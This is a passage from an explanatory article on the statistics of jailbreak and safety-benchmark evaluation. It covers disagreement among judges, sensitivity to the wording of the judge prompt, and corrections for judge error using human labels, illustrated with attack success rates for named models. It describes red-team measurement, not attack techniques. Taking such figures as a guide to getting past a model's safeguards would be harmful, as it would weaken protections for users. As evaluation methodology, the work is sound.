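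These accuracy figures are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary evaluation. People labelled only responses that another judge model had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The correction also covers only false positives, because nobody looked for harmful responses that this other judge had missed. For rankings, the claim that judges do little better than a coin flip matters less than the finding that their accuracy depends on the combination of attack and model.

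### Three ways of judging the same attacks

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the judges' results differed most for one class of attacks, which they tested on three models with 50 requests each. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0% (144 of 150). A judge model that assessed whether the response was specific and convincing gave 2.7% (4 of 150), and a fine-tuned classifier gave 62.7%. This class ranked first of eight by keyword matching and by the classifier, but last by the judge model.

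Sampling error can't explain a gap of 93 points, but the content of the responses might. Of 50 final responses from Vicuna-7B, 31 only restated the request, without using a refusal phrase or giving any help.

The model ranking was much more stable than the attack ranking. Averaging the published rates over all eight attacks puts the models in the same order under all three methods.

| Model | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Judge model |
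|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

The same judge model can give quite different results when its instructions are reworded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording.

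The rankings changed much less. Zhang compared them using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96). Six models form 15 pairs, so this average corresponds to slightly less than one reversed pair per comparison.

The reversals were among the middle-ranked models. Zhang resampled the requests and counted how often at least two of the 12 wordings put a pair in different orders. This happened in 84% of resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 68% for Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet. A resample counts even if only one wording gives a different order from the other 11, so a high percentage doesn't mean that many wordings reversed the pair. In the published rates, GLM-5 looked safer than Sonnet under only two wordings, and Kimi looked less safe than Sonnet under only one.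 Sonnet was also the judge in these comparisons, and its errors on its own responses may differ from its errors on other models' responses.

Copyright requests caused most of the instability. The share of harmful verdicts on them varied by 39.6 points across wordings, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. An evaluator who cares about weapons or cybercrime would probably get a much more stable result by leaving them out.

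In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74. The drop suggests that changing the judge model adds reversals, although the design partly mixes the effect of the judge with that of the wording.

### What a fixed benchmark still supports

A fixed benchmark can support a descriptive claim that doesn't extend to other prompts, such as that a named judge flagged fewer of A's responses than of B's on these 400 prompts. This is useful for checking whether a new version of a model has got worse on a known list of requests. NIST points out that the usual interval, based on $s/\sqrt n$, is too wide for a claim about expected performance on such a list. Calling a model "more robust" goes beyond a descriptive claim. A descriptive claim should name the prompts, the judge and the attack settings.

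Large gaps between models also tend to persist when the judge or attack changes. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was at least 12 points above MiniMax M2's under all 12 of Zhang's wordings. In tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's attack success rate was at least 50% on all 30 attacks, while gpt-oss-120b's was zero on half of them, so only a very unusual choice of attacks would make GPT-3.5-Turbo look more robust.

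Much of the variation between judges also cancels in a comparison, because a strict judge is usually strict with every model. In Zhang's published results, the rates for GLM-5 and Sonnet each have a standard deviation of about 6 points across the 12 wordings, but the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 2.4 points. That is still about as large as the sampling error of an unpaired comparison on 400 prompts, so it matters for models with similar scores.

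### Treating attacks and judges as samples

An evaluator who wants to generalize to other attacks and judges can treat the ones they used as samples, just as they treat prompts. If every combination is tested, the variance of the average gap between two models is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n_{\text{prompts}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}}}{n_{\text{attacks}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{n_{\text{judges}}}$$

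Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gap across prompts, attacks or judges. Adding prompts shrinks only the first of these three terms. The full formula has further terms for combinations, such as a judge that is harsh on one model's answers to one kind of prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues' judge model put the average attack success rate 24 points higher for Vicuna-7B than for Qwen3-8B. If the 400 results for each model were independent, the 95% interval would be 24 ± 6 points. Treating the eight attacks as the sample widens it to 24 ± 24, which only just reaches zero. Vicuna's rate is still significantly higher than Llama 2-7B's on this basis (p = 0.009). This analysis assumes that the eight attacks resemble a random draw from the attacks that matter, which nobody can guarantee.

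*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this approach to judges. Three judge models scored 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. In the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these sources of variance. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

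These percentages apply to an average score, so they overstate the problem for a ranking. If one judge gives every model lower marks, that adds to the 43.8% but doesn't change the gap between two models. The evaluator should calculate that gap separately for each judge and see how much it varies. With only three judges, a 95% interval for the average gap extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, so it will often be too wide to separate similar models.

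### Sensitivity ranges

If there are too few judges or attacks to treat as a sample, an evaluator can report the gap between two models' scores under each reasonable choice. Zhang suggests giving the range of results across several wordings of the judge prompt. When comparing models, the range of the gap is more useful than the range of each model's score. For example, "A was safer under 11 of 12 wordings, with gaps from −1 to 7 points" would show readers how much the ranking depends on the wording.

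Such a range ignores sampling error unless each gap has its own interval, so it isn't a confidence interval. The evaluator should choose the options before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen them can easily get a range that excludes zero by dropping a judge.

A report can give break-even values instead of listing options. In the invented examples above, the ranking changes if weapons requests exceed 23% of the mix, or if the judge wrongly flags more than 8.4% of A's safe responses. Readers can then decide whether those conditions are plausible.

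### Correcting the judge with human labels

An evaluator can also estimate the judge's errors and remove them. People label some of the responses, which gives estimates of $s$ and $f$. Solving the formula for the flagged share then gives the corrected failure rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance is

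$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of responses the judge scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers that people labelled safe and harmful.

The correction can require many labels, even with unlimited judge scores. In one of their examples, with $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 30%, an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200. For a rare failure, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating $f$. Suppose a model fails 4% of the time and a judge with $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 5% scores 1,000 responses. With 100 labelled responses of each kind, the standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 for a perfect judge. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between the two kinds.

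Lee and colleagues show that $s$ and $f$ can be estimated once and used for every model if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly harmful. Otherwise, correcting the judge's scores this way can make a comparison less accurate, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The judge in that example had to recognize correct answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction based on shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

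The shared correction made things worse because the judge was much better at assessing one model than the other, with $s - f$ at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, with an interval for the difference. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing a correction, but a small one isn't proof that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

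Prediction-powered inference, which uses separate labels for each model, was more reliable in Fiedler's tests. It starts from the human-labelled failure rate and adjusts it using the judge:

$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose people find 6 harmful responses in a random 100, and the judge flags 10% of those 100 but 9% of all responses. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $6 + (9 - 10) = 5\%$. If the judge is poor, the method sets $\lambda$ near zero, so the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. For the biology questions, the method put the models in the right order but exaggerated the gap between them, estimating 14.9 points with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when a judge is this poor, rather than seeking a better correction.

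For an evaluation with 50 prompts and two models, people can score all 100 responses. This takes no more labels than a useful correction of the judge model's scores would, and it removes the judge model's errors. Human labellers make mistakes too, so they should score the responses without knowing which model wrote them.
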